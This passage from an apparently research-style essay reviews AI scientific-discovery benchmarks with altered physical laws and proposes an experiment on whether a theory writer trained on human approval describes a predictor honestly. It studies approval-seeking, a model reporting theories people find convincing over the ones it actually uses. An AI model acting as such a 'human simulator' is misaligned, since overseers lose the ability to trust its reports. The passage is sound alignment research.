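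The system in *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) is the closest of these to a theory writer with an opaque predictor. It uses Centaur to find human choices that are predictable but that the current written theory gets wrong. A reasoning model then uses these cases to revise the theory. This is a sensible way to find where a theory is incomplete, but the reasoning model receives no information about how Centaur predicted the choices, only that it did. At the plant, the same procedure would reject A and accept either B (vapor makes the meter read high) or C (the higher yield with patches), because both correctly predict the cases that A gets wrong.

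### Benchmarks with known laws

Researchers can grade a theory against the truth when they have invented the world it describes. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the benchmark NewtonBench has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each with an altered version of a familiar law. The AI system chooses its own experiments and has to recover the altered law, so recalling the textbook version isn't enough.

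*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses two scores for NewtonBench. A language model judges whether the submitted formula is equivalent to the true one, ignoring the values of physical constants, and the second score is the formula's prediction error on 5,000 inputs. These scores can conflict. Suppose the true force is e^(−r/100)/r² and a system submits 1/r². For distances up to 2, the submitted law is off by at most about 2%, which might be rated excellent on a benchmark. At a distance of 100, it is too large by a factor of 2.7.

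In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), for instance, the judge sees the true law beside the submitted one, which a referee reading a new theory cannot do, so its approval depends on the truth. Because the laws are altered, a system that wrote what a physicist would expect before seeing the data would get these tasks wrong. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) extends the idea to a simulated room of movable balls, where each scene after the first changes one law of ordinary physics.

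In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) score explanations and predictions separately. Their benchmark has 22 simulated worlds, some with hidden particles or forces that change over time. An AI agent places test particles, observes their noisy paths, and then submits a short written explanation and a program that predicts motion. The researchers test the program on new particles, and a language model compares the explanation with a rubric that experts wrote for that world.

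To pass a world, an agent needs a high explanation score and a prediction error below 10% of the variance in the particles' paths. The strongest of 11 models passed about half the worlds, and they consistently failed where they had to discover something hidden. The model with the lowest prediction error did not give the best explanations. It also gained less from extra rounds of experiments, which Wiemann and colleagues interpret as a tendency to fit the data without revising its picture of the world.

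This is direct evidence that predictive accuracy and good explanation don't always go together. It isn't evidence of dishonesty, because the benchmark doesn't check whether the explanation matches what the agent's program does or how the model arrived at it. For example, an explanation that left out an unseen particle would lose the same points whether or not the agent's program included the particle.

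*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) also shows that a good fit can mislead: on a nuclear physics task, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. The agents also failed to consistently pick the best law from their own candidates. So a system can submit a worse theory than the best one it produced, and the cause may be poor selection rather than an attempt to please anyone.

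### What the scoring rules would select at the plant

The next table applies these rules to the yield meter, assuming B is true and the chemists trust their meter. The entries are inferred from how each rule works.

| Scoring rule | Where it appears | Theory it would favor |
|---|---|---|
| A judge's rating of plausibility | THEORIZER | A, if the judge shares the chemists' trust |
| Agreement with later papers | THEORIZER | A or B, depending on how later researchers measured yields |
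| A critic's rating of interest | The cognitive science proposal | Uncertain: A is shorter, B is more surprising |
| Prediction error in normal operation | NewtonBench's second score, if it sampled only familiar conditions | B or C |
| Prediction of experiments chosen to separate the theories | AutoCog | B |
| Equivalence to the known law | NewtonBench's first score | B |

The first rule rewards acceptance, and the fourth and fifth reward prediction. The second rewards a mix of both, because people decide which results to publish and how to describe them. The third depends on the critic's taste. The last rewards truth, but researchers can use it only where they already know the answer.

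None of the rules checks honesty. If the predictor relied on C, the last two would still favor B.

### An experiment on approval and honesty

None of these studies trains a theory writer on human approval and then compares its theories with the known workings of a predictor. The design below would do this by combining Liu and colleagues' networks, which seem to use different theories of the same orbits, with the benchmarks' altered laws, which people wouldn't expect.

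1. Train pairs of predictors on the same orbits, one that sees 2 past positions and one that sees 100. Probes can't establish which theory a network uses, so the researchers should also change the force or the ellipse in its internal state and check that its forecasts move accordingly.
2. Train a theory writer on the internal states of the 2-position predictors. People who know physics see each theory with the orbits and reward the one they find most convincing. The training worlds should include several familiar force laws, such as gravity and the pull of a spring, or the theory writer could simply learn to print Newton's law every time.
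3. Stop the training and give it cases where the honest theory and the acceptable one differ.

| Case | Honest theory | Theory that people would probably prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Training: familiar force, 2 positions | The familiar force law | The same |
| Test: ordinary gravity, 100 positions | Ellipses | Newton's law |
| Test: gravity that fades faster than 1/r², 2 positions | The altered law | Newton's law with an unseen planet |

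The first test checks honesty more cleanly. Both predictors in a pair learned from the same orbits, so a theory writer that ignored their internal states would have no basis for describing them differently. The second test is closer to what people want from an AI scientist. Its preferred theory is respectable, since astronomers found Neptune by that kind of reasoning, and it might fit the data as well as C if it posited enough unseen planets.

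A theory writer might also fail because it can't read an unfamiliar predictor. Researchers could check this by training a second theory writer on correct descriptions of both kinds of predictor and testing it in new worlds. If it succeeded, the information would at least be readable. A third theory writer could receive the orbits but no internal states. If it wrote the same theories as the theory writer trained on approval, the one trained on approval was probably behaving as a human simulator.

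Researchers could then repeat the training with a penalty on the theory writer's complexity, its computation time or the length of its theories. This would test the penalties directly on theories, in cases where the right answer is known. I expect the length penalty would help with the altered law if people's preferred theory needed several unseen planets. It would probably make little difference to the choice between ellipses and Newton's law, since both are short.

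Even a clear success would leave ontology mismatch untested, because people already have the concepts of force and ellipse. A network like Vafa's would be a more realistic predictor, but someone would first have to work out what theory, if any, it relies on.
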